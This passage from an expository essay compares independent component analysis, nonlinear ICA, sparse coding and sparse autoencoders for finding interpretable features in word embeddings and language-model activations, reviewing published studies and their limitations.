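*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) solves this problem with additional data. Each observation x comes with an auxiliary variable u, such as the time of a recording, the class of an image or the text that accompanies it. The distribution of every source depends on u, but the sources are independent of each other given u.

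This helps because the components must now be independent for each value of u separately. Suppose u is the kind of text, and the spread of the "cars" values differs between motoring magazines and cookbooks. The percentiles that make a blend look independent in the magazines will generally fail to do so in the cookbooks, while the true sources are independent in both.

The method trains a neural network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The network first computes features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and then scores the pair with a sum in which each term depends on only one feature and u:

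score = ψ₁(h₁(x), u) + ψ₂(h₂(x), u) + … + ψₙ(hₙ(x), u).

With unlimited data and under certain conditions, the features h₁ to hₙ are the original sources, except that each may be stretched, compressed or reversed. The order of the words on such a component would be meaningful, but the distances between their values would not.

The most demanding condition is that u must affect the sources strongly and in enough different ways. For n sources, the proof requires at least 2n + 1 values of u with sufficiently different effects, so 300 sources require 601 values. The 58 part-of-speech categories that Honkela and colleagues used would be enough for at most 28 sources. The condition also fails if the effects are too simple, for instance if u changes only the means and variances of Gaussian sources.

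A researcher can't fix the shortage by computing u from the word vectors, for example by sorting them into 601 clusters. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner show that if u is a function of x, the sources are no longer independent for a fixed u. In their simulations, which used artificial data with 65,536 observations and only five dimensions, the method performed about as well as an earlier one for time series.

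Neighbouring words would be a more natural choice of u, since there are thousands of them and each occurs with a different selection of target words. The training task closely resembles that of SGNS, which also learns to distinguish real pairs from random ones. In a simpler version of the theory, the score contains an inner product of a vector computed from x and another computed from u, similar to the one in SGNS. The features are then determined only up to a linear transformation, which linear ICA can find if the sources are also independent overall.

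The theory of nonlinear ICA does not directly justify running ICA on SGNS vectors, although this looks like the last step of nonlinear ICA. The theory assumes that a smooth function of hidden sources produced the data x, but SGNS starts from a list of words, which have no coordinates until training assigns them.

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict the mixing function instead of adding data. They assume that each source influences the mixing independently of the others, which rules out several of the false solutions. The restriction has to be chosen carefully, because some restrictions leave only linear functions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that this happens if the directions in which the sources move x must be perpendicular and of unit length at every point.

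### Would nonlinear ICA raise the limit?

The usual forms of nonlinear ICA would not give word vectors more components. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner assume n sources for n observed coordinates, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) also uses a mixing function between spaces of the same dimension. A smooth function with a smooth inverse must preserve the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues' suggestion might produce better components from fastText vectors, but there would still be 300 of them.

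Nonlinear functions can easily create more uncorrelated components than dimensions. If y is a standard Gaussian coordinate, y and (y² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated and both have variance 1, so one dimension produces two components. But the second adds no information, because it is a function of y.

*ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti et al., 2020) does allow more features than observed variables. Its model uses one neural network to compute features of x and another to compute features of the auxiliary variable, then takes their inner product. With more features than dimensions, the paper's theorem determines the features only up to a linear transformation, so an individual feature still has no fixed meaning. A stronger theorem in the paper identifies individual features up to order and scale, but it requires that there be no more features than dimensions.

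Nonlinear components would also be harder to use. With linear ICA, a word vector is a sum of fixed directions, and the "cars" direction is the same for *ferrari* and *toyota*. With a nonlinear mixing function, the effect of raising the "cars" value could depend on the word's other values, so equations like *ferrari* = [cars] + [italian] would no longer describe how the vector is built. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that components computed by deep networks are often very difficult to interpret, and suggest that nonlinear ICA may be more useful for preparing data for other tasks, such as classification.

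## Independent components compared with sparse dictionaries

Unlike ICA, sparse methods can learn more features than the embedding has dimensions. They assume that each word has only a few features from a large dictionary, and this assumption is often enough to work out which features a vector contains.

### Many features, few at a time

Suppose each of 3,000 features is represented by a random unit vector in 300 dimensions. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√300, or about 0.058, in size. If a word has ten of the features at strength 1, its vector is the sum of those ten unit vectors. To test for a feature, we take the inner product of the word's vector with the feature's vector. The result is close to 1 if the word has the feature. Otherwise it is a sum of ten small cosines, typically about √10·0.058 ≈ 0.18 in size. With a cutoff of 0.7, the test would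 find about 96 percent of the features that are present and wrongly report about one feature for every five words.

With 100 features per word instead of ten, the small cosines would typically add up to about 0.58, and more than 300 features the word doesn't have would pass the same cutoff. The method therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on the size of the dictionary.

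In practice nobody knows the directions in advance, and related features may have similar ones. Sparse coding estimates the directions and the words' values together. If xᵢ is the vector of word i, D is a dictionary with one direction per column and aᵢ lists the word's values, the program minimises

Σᵢ (‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ‖aᵢ‖₁) + τ‖D‖².

The first term is the error in rebuilding the word vectors. In the second, ‖aᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in aᵢ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on using features, which pushes many values to exactly zero. Without the last term, the program could make the directions longer and the values smaller, which would lower the second term without changing the fit. A common procedure alternates between improving the values and improving the directions.

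In the earlier two-dimensional example, *jockey* and *lancia* shared the vector (0.71, 0.71), which can be written as 1 for racing or as 0.71 each for cars and Italian. The absolute values add up to 1 in the first case and 1.41 in the second. Sparse coding favors the smaller sum, so it represents both words as racing. It does the same for a word with the value 1 for both cars and Italian, because a single racing value of 1.41 is smaller than the sum of 2 for the separate values. Sparse coding can therefore hide a combination like *ferrari* = [cars] + [italian] if the dictionary contains a direction halfway between the two.

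### Sparse coding of word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used this objective in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* to turn 300-dimensional GloVe and skip-gram vectors into 3,000-dimensional ones. About 91 percent of the new values were zero for GloVe and 92 percent for skip-gram. That still leaves about 240 to 270 nonzero values per word, almost as many as the original 300, so the new vectors are sparse only relative to the size of the dictionary.

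In a word intrusion test with three judges, Faruqui and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 57 percent on the original coordinates to 71 percent on the sparse ones. They tested only the 25 highest-variance coordinates for each of four kinds of vectors, so the result may not hold for the rest. The sparse vectors also raised the average score on one similarity task and six classification tasks from 71.0 to 75.2.

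Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, used a much stricter limit to separate the senses of a word. In their theory, the vector of *tie* is roughly a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word, with more frequent senses weighted more. To test this, they replaced random pairs of words in a corpus with made-up words and trained vectors for them. For GloVe, the cosine between the trained and predicted vectors averaged 0.91 with 1,000 pairs and was still 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which made up about 90 percent of the vocabulary.

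The senses can't be recovered from the average alone, since infinitely many sets of vectors have the same average. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 directions that all words could share, and allowed each word at most five. For *tie*, the words nearest to the five directions include, in order, *trousers* and *blouse*; *season* and *teams*; *scoreline* and *goalless*; *wires* and *cables*; and *operatic* and *soprano*. The fifth direction is a mistake, as a word's fourth or fifth direction often was. Allowing more than five directions per word made the results worse, because the extra values were too small to tell from noise.

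The dictionary size of 2,000 was chosen by running the program several times from different starting points. Many directions recurred almost unchanged across runs, and merging the duplicates from two runs gave a dictionary of about the same size. About 100 of the directions had no recognisable meaning.

In another test, the program had to identify a word's senses in a list of 20, most of which belonged to other words. When it chose four, 65 percent of its choices were right and it found 75 percent of the true senses, about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English. But the program also used the word's own vector, because 2,000 directions are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary. ICA can also separate senses (*light* had high values on both [spectrum] and [boxing]), but it has only 300 axes.

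*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2021) applied sparse coding to fastText vectors. Its dictionary needed no labels because it consisted of the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words, plus 11 directions for grammatical properties such as past tense. In a randomly chosen example, the vector for *carbon* is 0.79 × *nitrogen* + 0.30 × *fossil* + 0.13 × *wood*, plus grammatical and smaller terms.

These equations are readable but inexact. With about 20 nonzero values per word, accuracy on analogies fell from 0.88 to 0.20. When Templeton used the sparse values to rebuild ordinary 300-dimensional vectors, accuracy was 0.33, so most of the loss came from information missing in the 20 values. With about 127 values per word, the sparse vectors scored 0.50 and the rebuilt ones 0.83, so most of the loss came from comparing words by their sparse values. That comparison treats all directions as perpendicular, even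 ones that may overlap, such as those for *nitrogen* and *carbon dioxide*. ICA avoids both losses if one keeps all the components.

### A sparse autoencoder for word2vec and GloVe

Sparse coding has to solve a separate optimisation problem for every new word. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces this with a small neural network, whose encoder computes the features from a word's vector and whose decoder rebuilds the vector from the features. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (*SPINE*, 2017) trained an SAE with 1,000 features on the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors of 15,000 common words, and another on the word2vec vectors of the same words.

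Each feature in SPINE has a value z between 0 and 1. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, features whose average over all words exceeds 0.15, and, through the term z(1 − z), values in the middle of the range. With 1,000 features, an average of 0.15 allows a mean of 150 fully active features per word.

Subramanian and colleagues gave 300 randomly chosen features of each kind to crowdworkers and took the majority answer of three people. They also tested the original coordinates and the method of Faruqui and colleagues, with 1,000 features instead of 3,000. The table shows how often people found the intruder.

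| Vectors | Original coordinates | Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23% | 28% | 68% |
| word2vec | 26% | 42% | 75% |

The difference is large, but the setup favoured SPINE. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic measure of how well the top words fit together, whereas the rival method kept the settings its inventors had chosen for a similarity task.

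SPINE's scores are also far higher than the 42 percent that people reached on ICA components in Musil and Mareček's test, but that test included the unreadable ends of ICA components, whereas SPINE features have no negative end. If 276 ICA directions are readable, as estimated earlier, and each belongs to a different component, testing only the better end of each component would have given about 63 percent. SPINE's use of majority answers would explain part of the remaining difference.

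SPINE's features became more readable when there were 2,000 or more of them, but the vectors became much less useful for other tasks. With 500, the features were less readable. In the extreme case, if every word had its own feature, the features would be perfectly readable but would contain no information about which words are similar. A readability score therefore means little without a measure of how much of the original vectors the features preserve.

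### Overcomplete ICA

Like sparse dictionaries, overcomplete ICA allows more features than dimensions. It assumes, as ICA generally does, that the sources are independent and non-Gaussian, rather than that few are active at once. FastICA can't find more features than dimensions because its axes must be perpendicular after whitening.

*Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* describes an algorithm that computes the covariance matrix of the data many times with different weights. Each time, a data point x counts in proportion to e^(t·x), where t is a new random vector. If the sources are independent, every one of these matrices has the form

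ω₁d₁d₁ᵀ + ω₂d₂d₂ᵀ + … + ωₖdₖdₖᵀ,

where d₁ to dₖ are the directions of the sources and only the numbers ω₁ to ωₖ depend on t. With enough matrices, the program knows which space they span. It then searches this space for matrices of the form ddᵀ, each of which should reveal one direction.

Experiments suggest that the algorithm works for up to about d²/4 sources, or 22,500 in 300 dimensions. The proven limit is about 3,400 for random directions. Either number would be enough for a very detailed dictionary of word meanings. However, the user has to choose the number of sources, and computing each word's values still requires another method, such as sparse coding, which again assumes that few features are active. The weights e^(t·x) might also cause problems for word vectors, since a few extreme words could dominate each matrix.

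The directions themselves can be ambiguous when there are very few dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* gives an example with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which match those of cars, Italian and racing except in length. If the racing source is Gaussian, the same data can arise with racing in the direction (1, 2) instead, for suitable distributions of the other two sources. Ordinary ICA allows one Gaussian source, but here one is enough to make the directions ambiguous. This is hardly a concern in 300 dimensions, because almost any set of up to 44,850 directions is identifiable with one Gaussian source.

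### Sparse autoencoders for language models

Researchers later moved from word vectors to activations, the vectors that a language model computes for each piece of text as it passes through the model's layers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists SPINE among the forerunners of this work. A typical SAE, in the form given by *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), computes

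z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Vz + c,

where x is the activation, z the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt activation. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the same balance of error and price as in sparse coding. Each feature is a weighted sum with a cutoff, like the test in the example with 3,000 random directions. It works if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few features are active, but it would fail for racing in two dimensions.

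Training SAEs for language models takes a lot of computing power. Liu and Han give the example of Gemma Scope, a public collection of hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the whole project used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The user must also choose the number of features and the value of λ, and may want a separate SAE for every layer.

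The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on its random start. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30 percent of features are shared when the same SAE is trained again from a different random start. ICA has a similar weakness, since only 39 percent of the components of English fastText were stable over ten runs. The two percentages come from different measures and data, so they don't show which method is more stable.

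### ICA on the token embeddings of language models

In June 2026, Liu and Han published *ICA Lens*, which uses ICA as a first step in analyzing language models because it takes less compute. They studied GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. An earlier comparison had found ICA weaker than SAEs, but Liu and Han think that result understates ICA's performance because the comparison used a standard version of FastICA that often fails to converge when run on activations.

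In the part of their study closest to fastText, Liu and Han ran ICA on the models' input embeddings, which give each token one fixed vector. The embedding matrices have 50,257 rows in GPT-2, 256,000 in Gemma and 248,320 in Qwen. Liu and Han looked at the five strongest components of some words that often appear in analogies. The table shows some of the results for Qwen.

| Words | Shared components | Other strong components |
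|---|---|---|
| *king*, *queen* | Royal | *king*: Letter K; *queen*: Woman/Female, Letter Q |
| *father*, *mother* | Parent | *father*: Men/Male; *mother*: Woman/Female, Birth/Pregnancy |
| *actor*, *actress* | Act, Film/Movie, Builder/Creator | *actress*: Woman/Female |

The classic analogy *king* − *man* + *woman* ≈ *queen* treats the difference between *king* and *queen* as a single step. ICA splits this difference into several components, including one for gender and one for the initial letter. *Queen* and *actress* have a strong female component, but *king* and *actor* have no male component among their top five, though a weaker one may exist further down the list. Liu and Han chose these words because they are well known, so the example doesn't show how often ICA gives such clear results.

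The letter components are surprising because the model receives each token as a number, without its spelling. It must have learned the initial letters from how tokens are used in text. Components for spelling would be easier to explain in fastText, which uses letter sequences directly.

### Labelling 150 components

To test whether people can interpret ICA components in general, Liu and Han drew 50 at random from each of the three models, using all layers but only components that had settled during the search. Expert annotators, whom the paper does not name, then labelled the side of each component with the most extreme value.

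The annotators looked at the texts in which a component had its strongest values, proposed a label and wrote sentences to test it. For instance, they labelled one GPT-2 component "After". Its value was −22.4 at the word *after* in a sentence about playing outside after homework, but only −1.0 when they replaced *after* with *when*. They labelled another "Gaming language" because its value was 21.5 in a sentence of advice to video game players, but 0.2 in a similarly structured sentence about a dinner.

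The annotators were highly confident in 127 labels and moderately confident in eight. Seven labels explained the component only partly, and eight components remained unclear. The most common labels were single words or groups of words (54 components), followed by short phrases (33). A second expert then wrote new test sentences for the 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 supported and six partly supported.

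These rates are high, even compared with the 77 percent of components that Musil and Mareček's annotator could interpret. But the second expert only had to check the first expert's label, which is easier than arriving at the same label independently. The annotators also didn't label any PCA components or random directions for comparison, so we can't tell how many directions with no special meaning a determined expert would also find labels for.

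Only five of the 150 components came from the input embeddings. Four of them received confident labels: "kick", "Smiley emoji", "Where" and "Sort". They are narrower than fastText topics such as ships or meals, perhaps because a table of tokens has separate entries for *kick*, *Kick* and *kicks*, which make up a compact group. Five components are too few to say whether this is typical.

### ICA and SAEs on the same activations

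Liu and Han first compared how values are distributed along each direction. In all three models, the directions of public SAEs had higher excess kurtosis than random directions, and ICA directions had the highest. This is expected for ICA, which searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because the SAE training objective does not include kurtosis. It suggests that both methods respond to the same property of the data, which is that some directions have large values for a few tokens and small values for the rest.

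They then ran two tests from SAEBench, a standard benchmark for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures how well a few features can classify a text. To recognise news stories about world affairs, for example, the program averages each feature over the tokens of each story and picks the k features whose averages differ most between these stories and others. It then trains a simple classifier on only those k features. Over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, it also outperformed SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

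The other test, targeted probe perturbation, trains a classifier for each category, sets the N features most closely linked to one category to zero, and measures how much each classifier's performance drops. If the set of features is good, only the classifier for the chosen category gets worse. ICA scored higher than the SAEs when the test removed a small or medium number of features. When it removed many, the SAEs did about as well as ICA and sometimes better.

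The same N can produce different amounts of change in the two methods. ICA on GPT-2 has at most 768 components, which Liu and Han split into 1,536 positive and negative sides. Removing 100 sides removes 6.5 percent of the total, while removing 100 features from an SAE with 16,000 removes 0.6 percent. One ICA component also usually carries more of an activation than one SAE feature, so ICA can have a larger effect at small N and do more unintended damage at large N. The result is useful for changing a model with few interventions, but it doesn't show that ICA's features are more accurate.

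The test itself is also open to doubt. Liu and Han say that it shouldn't be interpreted in isolation, and refer to Chanin, who advises against using it at all. Chanin ran the test five times on one SAE with 50 features removed. The scores averaged 0.094, and two single scores would have to differ by about 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 50 or more features removed, scores also fell as SAEs were trained for longer, which would imply, if the test were valid, that training makes SAEs worse.

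Chanin then built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check how well SAEs recovered them. The test's scores had almost no correlation with the SAEs' true quality when ten features were removed (−0.03), but the correlation rose to 0.60 when 500 were removed. The test is therefore least reliable when few features are removed, which is when ICA did best.

Sparse probing did better in this audit, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.76 for single features that the SAEs should have learned. But at k = 16 almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on these features, although the SAEs differed clearly in quality. Two methods with similar probing scores may therefore differ in how well they recover features. Chanin studied only SAEs, so it is unknown how large these problems are for ICA.

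Finally, Liu and Han looked for the SAE feature closest in direction to each ICA component. The table shows the lowest, middle and highest cosines among the 50 labelled components of each model.

| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

For comparison, the closest of 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.15. The middle values are far above this, so chance does not explain the overlap between the methods. But two directions with a cosine of 0.44 are 64 degrees apart. In the middle and highest cases, the SAE feature was active on the token where the ICA component had its most extreme value. In the three lowest cases, the feature was inactive on that token, even though the annotators had found at least a partial label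 for each of those components. ICA therefore finds some readable directions that no single SAE feature matches.

The methods can also divide the same text differently. In a sentence about a visit to a bank, several ICA components stayed active over *bank*, *deposit*, *check* and *cash*, while most SAE features peaked on a single word.

### What applies to fastText vectors

The results for input embeddings are the most relevant to fastText. They make it plausible that a fastText component can isolate one part of a familiar relation, such as royalty or gender. The components for sentence structure, repetition or long-range context have no counterpart in fastText, because it gives each word a single fixed vector. The two SAEBench results also do not carry over directly, because they depend on how a model's layers represent whole texts.

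The main argument for ICA over SAEs, that it takes less compute, is also much weaker for word vectors. Training a dictionary on 50,000 vectors takes little compute, and Templeton could process 30,000 words in a few hours without a GPU. A better reason to use ICA on fastText is that it preserves all the information and does not require choosing a dictionary size.

The small number of words limits how large a useful dictionary can be. If each of 50,000 words has ten active features, a dictionary of 3,000 features averages about 167 words per feature, but one of 16,000 averages only about 31, and many of its features would depend on a few rare words. The dictionaries of 1,000 to 3,000 features in the older studies are therefore a more realistic model for fastText than the large SAEs of recent years.

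The older studies also give the best evidence that sparse features of static vectors can be readable. They tested word2vec and GloVe with different judges and rules from those used for ICA, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better. A fair comparison would run ICA and a sparse autoencoder on the same fastText vectors, ask the same people about one end of each component or feature, and measure how well each method preserves the similarities between words.

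## What a component shows about the embedding, the corpus and meaning

Someone who sees *cars*, *car* and *ferrari* at the top of a component may draw several conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence. They might conclude that the word vectors spread out in this direction by more than chance, that cars are a natural category of English, that features like this one explain the form of the vectors, or that a program using the vectors relies on such features.

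### Patterns in noise

ICA is a form of projection pursuit, a family of methods that search a data set for directions along which the points form an interesting, usually non-Gaussian, pattern. The search can find such a direction even when the data have no real structure. Suppose we give 100 words random vectors in 300 dimensions and look for a direction on which ten chosen words have the value 3 and the other 90 have the value −1/3. This gives 100 linear equations in 300 unknown coordinates, which have infinitely many solutions, so we could find a "component" for any ten words.

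Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied Gaussian noise as both the number of dimensions p and the number of points n grow. If p/n grows without limit, then for any distribution there is a direction along which the projected points approximate it. If p/n approaches a positive constant, some non-Gaussian distributions are still possible. The projected points look Gaussian in every direction only if p/n falls to zero. They name ICA among the methods this affects.

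For the fastText vectors, p/n is only 300/50,000 = 0.006, and Yamagiwa and colleagues add that many axes recurred across languages. The recurrence is the stronger argument, at least for the axes that match well, because chance patterns in Spanish vectors are unlikely to match those in English vectors. The theorem behind the ratio argument describes a limit, and 0.006 is not zero.

*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (Huang, Sellke and Sun, 2026) determines which distributions a large class of algorithms can find in Gaussian noise when the ratio p/n of dimensions to data points is fixed. A simpler version of its theorem ignores the signs of the values. It implies that if we sort the values along a direction these algorithms find in noise and compare them with those of a bell curve, the typical (root mean square) difference is at most √(p/n), which is about 0.08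 for fastText. The invented "cars" source from the kurtosis example differs from a bell curve by about 0.61. FastICA may not belong to the class of algorithms in the theorem, and the limit is exact only for very large tables, but a component even roughly like this source would be very unlikely to come from noise.

A direct control would be easy to run:

1. Draw 50,000 vectors from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix as the fastText vectors.
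2. Whiten them and run FastICA with the same settings as before.
3. Record the skewness, kurtosis and log-cosh score of all 300 components.
4. Repeat this many times to see how large the scores become by chance.

Whitening removes the covariances again, so uncorrelated noise would give nearly the same result. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared their English SGNS components with a Gaussian variable and found the components far less Gaussian. However, this baseline is too easy to beat, because the variable was not chosen by searching many directions, as the components were.

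The SGNS table also needs a different control, because it repeats frequent words. If *the* fills 6,000 of the 115,058 rows, a random vector in its place would also appear 6,000 times. A direction pointing at that vector would have an excess kurtosis of about 12, even though the vector is pure noise. The artificial table must therefore contain the same repetitions as the real one.

Passing the control would show that a component reflects something in the vectors, but not what it reflects. In fastText, for example, *car*, *car.* and *car-* have similar vectors partly because they share letter sequences, and a group of such forms can produce a spike just as a topic can.

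### A language or one corpus

Some components in Musil and Mareček's news vectors reflect newspaper content more than English in general. One has *R-Mich*, *D-Calif* and *R-Texas* near the top, which are labels that American newspapers attach to the names of members of Congress. Another lists pop groups such as *Coldplay*, *Metallica* and *Kasabian*, and a third is for basketball scores.

The component for famous Davids includes *Goliath* and the surnames *Copperfield*, *Beckham*, *Letterman* and *Petraeus*, which belong to a magician, a footballer, a talk show host and a general. The surnames share little except the first name that often precedes them. The component is readable once the connection is clear, but it reflects which words appear near *David* rather than what the surnames mean.

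Musil and Mareček conclude that the components do not seem to be semantic primitives as the linguist Anna Wierzbicka defines them. She believes that every language can express a small set of basic concepts, such as *good*, *want* and *someone*, and that people can build all other meanings from them. The result is weak evidence against primitives, because ICA would be a poor tool for finding them. It mostly finds directions on which a few words stand out, whereas if a concept forms part of thousands of words, many of those words would probably have moderate values for it.

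Musil and Mareček see a connection between ICA and componential analysis, in which linguists describe *woman*, for instance, as human, adult and female. Critics object that linguists have no objective procedure for finding such features. Anyone can run ICA, and Musil and Mareček argue that it lets us organise the lexicon by features that words either have or lack. This goes further than their evidence, because the results depend on the corpus and partly on the random start, people still have to label the components, and most components seem to have graded values.

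One could separate the effects of the language from those of the corpus by training embeddings on several kinds of English text, such as news, fiction and encyclopedia articles, and matching their components. If a food component appeared in all of them, newspaper style alone could not explain it. The component would still reflect what people write about, which can differ from how they categorize the world. For example, people write much more about cooking than about breathing, although breathing is just as familiar.

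### Gender and bias

Embeddings can differ in their components for people. Musil and Mareček note that the component for people in the news vectors does not separate words by gender. Apparently no other component in those vectors does either. Their Wikipedia vectors, however, have the component that runs from words for women to men's first names.

They suggest that ICA could help find biases, since a machine learning system might misuse a component related to a sensitive attribute. The Wikipedia component is not itself evidence of bias, because the words it places among those for women include *nun* and *abbess*, which refer to women by definition. Bias would appear in words that apply equally to both sexes. If *nurse* lay far towards the women's end and *engineer* far towards the men's, a program that ranked job applications could treat women and men differently as a result. Comparing the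 values of a few hundred job titles on this component with the share of women in each job would show whether the vectors follow the labour market or exaggerate it.

The news vectors could still be biased even though they have no gender component. Gender may be spread over many components, each with a small difference between *man* and *woman*, and a classifier could still add up these differences. For the same reason, removing a single component does not fix the bias, and *girl* stayed close to *woman* even without [female].

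We also can't tell from the two examples why the embeddings differ. Wikipedia has many biographies, which might make gender more prominent, but the difference could also come from variation between runs of ICA or of the training.

### From word counts to vectors

A component describes how words are arranged in the embedding, but explaining that arrangement has to start with the training. Levy and Goldberg provided the basic result in 2014 when they connected word2vec with the factorisation of a table of word associations, as *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) recounts.

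A small example shows how this works for SGNS. Suppose that *engine* occurs near *ferrari* 50 times in a corpus, although the frequencies of the two words would lead us to expect only 5 times by chance. With k = 5 random words for each real neighbour, training also presents *engine* as a false neighbour of *ferrari* about 25 times. The best prediction for the pair is then a probability of 50/75, or 2/3, that it is real. The logistic function gives 2/3 when the inner product u·v is log 2, or about 0.69. In general, the best score is

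u·v = log(actual count / count expected by chance) − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, here log 10. SGNS therefore approximates a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k, with inner products of 300-dimensional vectors, which have far too few coordinates to fit every entry exactly. The formula also assumes that random words are drawn in proportion to their frequency, while Yamagiwa and colleagues, for example, used the 3/4 power of the frequency.

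This result explains where the inner products come from, but it doesn't determine the axes or explain why the table of associations should have directions for royalty or gender.

### Deriving linear structure from attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, try to fill this gap. They assume that every word has d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1, and that each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. In the simplest case, attribute k multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + sₖ if they agree on it and by 1 − sₖ if they differ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

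PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁αᵢ₁αⱼ₁ + … + γ_dαᵢ_dαⱼ_d,

where αᵢₖ is the value of attribute k for word i, and γₖ grows with sₖ. Apart from the constant, this is the inner product of two vectors whose coordinates are √γₖ·αᵢₖ. Each attribute therefore contributes one direction to the embedding.

If "royal" and "male" are the only attributes, *king* is (1, 1), *man* is (−1, 1), *woman* is (−1, −1) and *queen* is (1, −1). *King* − *man* + *woman* gives (1, −1), which is *queen*. Rescaling the coordinates or rotating the vectors doesn't change this.

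The structure persists when data are noisy or missing. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues added noise and kept only 15 percent of the possible words, and analogies still worked very well. They also took a table of word associations from Wikipedia and erased the entries for the pairs that an analogy relies on, such as *king* with *queen*, and accuracy hardly fell. This makes sense if the relation depends on how *king* and *queen* associate with thousands of other words.

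Korchinski and colleagues build the vectors from eigenvectors and allow any orthonormal basis, so their theory gives no reason to prefer ICA's axes. But its assumptions are close to those of ICA's mixing model. If every combination of attributes exists as a word and each word counts once, the attributes are independent across the vocabulary. ICA would then recover them, provided there are no more attributes than dimensions. PCA could also recover them if their strengths γₖ were clearly different, but it would blend attributes of equal strength.

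However, the independence follows from the theory's assumptions, not from any fact about text. The theory also predicts the wrong shape for the components. Each attribute would divide the vocabulary in half and so have an excess kurtosis of −2, whereas every fastText component had positive excess kurtosis. If we weight words by their frequency instead, an attribute has positive excess kurtosis when it applies to less than about 21 percent of the running text. The theory could therefore fit the frequency-weighted SGNS vectors better than the fastText table, in which each word counts once.

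Korchinski and colleagues point out that some attributes may form a hierarchy, which conflicts with independence. For example, any word for a kind of beer is also a word for a kind of drink. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) assumes such a hierarchy, in which words occur together less often the farther apart they are on a tree of concepts. In real text, the average association does fall quickly with this distance. The word vectors again come from the leading eigenvectors of a table of associations, and each added dimension captures finer distinctions. This explains directions ordered by strength, as in PCA, but gives no reason to expect independent ones.

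*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) assumes instead that documents mix K topics, and proves that words with similar topic profiles get similar vectors. The vectors match the topic profiles only up to an orthogonal transformation, so the theory does not determine a particular set of axes. The theory also needs only K − 1 dimensions for K topics, because a document's topic shares add up to 1. In an embedding of that size, ICA could not give every topic its own component.

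These theories explain why embeddings have directions that correspond to features, but none derives independent components from the way people use words. A complete theory would also have to explain why ICA succeeds.

### What a program uses

The ICA axes have no special role in SGNS training or in a program that compares words by inner products. If a search engine ranks *toyota* close to *ferrari*, we can describe the result using the [cars] component, but the search engine never computes it.

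A program with learned weights is a more interesting case. Suppose that a classifier picks out stories about motoring by taking the average word vector x of each story and computing a score w·x. Since x is the sum of its component values s_c times their directions d_c, the score is

w·x = s₁(w·d₁) + s₂(w·d₂) + … + s₃₀₀(w·d₃₀₀).

The formula gives the exact contribution of each component, but it works just as well for 300 directions that nobody can interpret. Almost every direction contributes something, so a large contribution from [cars] would be informative only in comparison with the contributions of other directions.

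To test whether a classifier uses the [cars] component, one can set its value to zero for every word, run the classifier again and count the errors, then do the same with random directions of equal variance. If only removing [cars] makes the classifier miss stories about motoring while leaving its results on other stories unchanged, it is fair to say that the classifier uses this direction. Liu and Han's perturbation test on language models followed a similar plan. Without such a test, a readable list of top words shows only that the information is available.

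Even if a program uses a direction, a word's value on it may not show what the word means in a given sentence. In a static embedding, the value of *shore* on a component for ships and the sea combines the noun meaning "coast" with the verb in "shore up". As a rough model, suppose the value would be 6 for the noun and 0 for the verb, and each makes up half of the occurrences. The combined value is then about 3. A word that is moderately nautical in all its uses could have the same value, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the value alone. Korchinski and colleagues name words with several senses, such as *bank*, as a limitation of their theory for a similar reason.

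### ICA as an explanation of benchmark scores

In May 2026, *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* used ICA to study why some embedding models do better than others on benchmarks. The models embed whole texts, and the benchmark tasks consist of pairs, such as a sentence and its translation or a question and its answer. For each of 25 models, the researchers ran ICA with 32 components on the texts from both sides of the pairs. They then measured the average difference between the two texts of a pair on each component.

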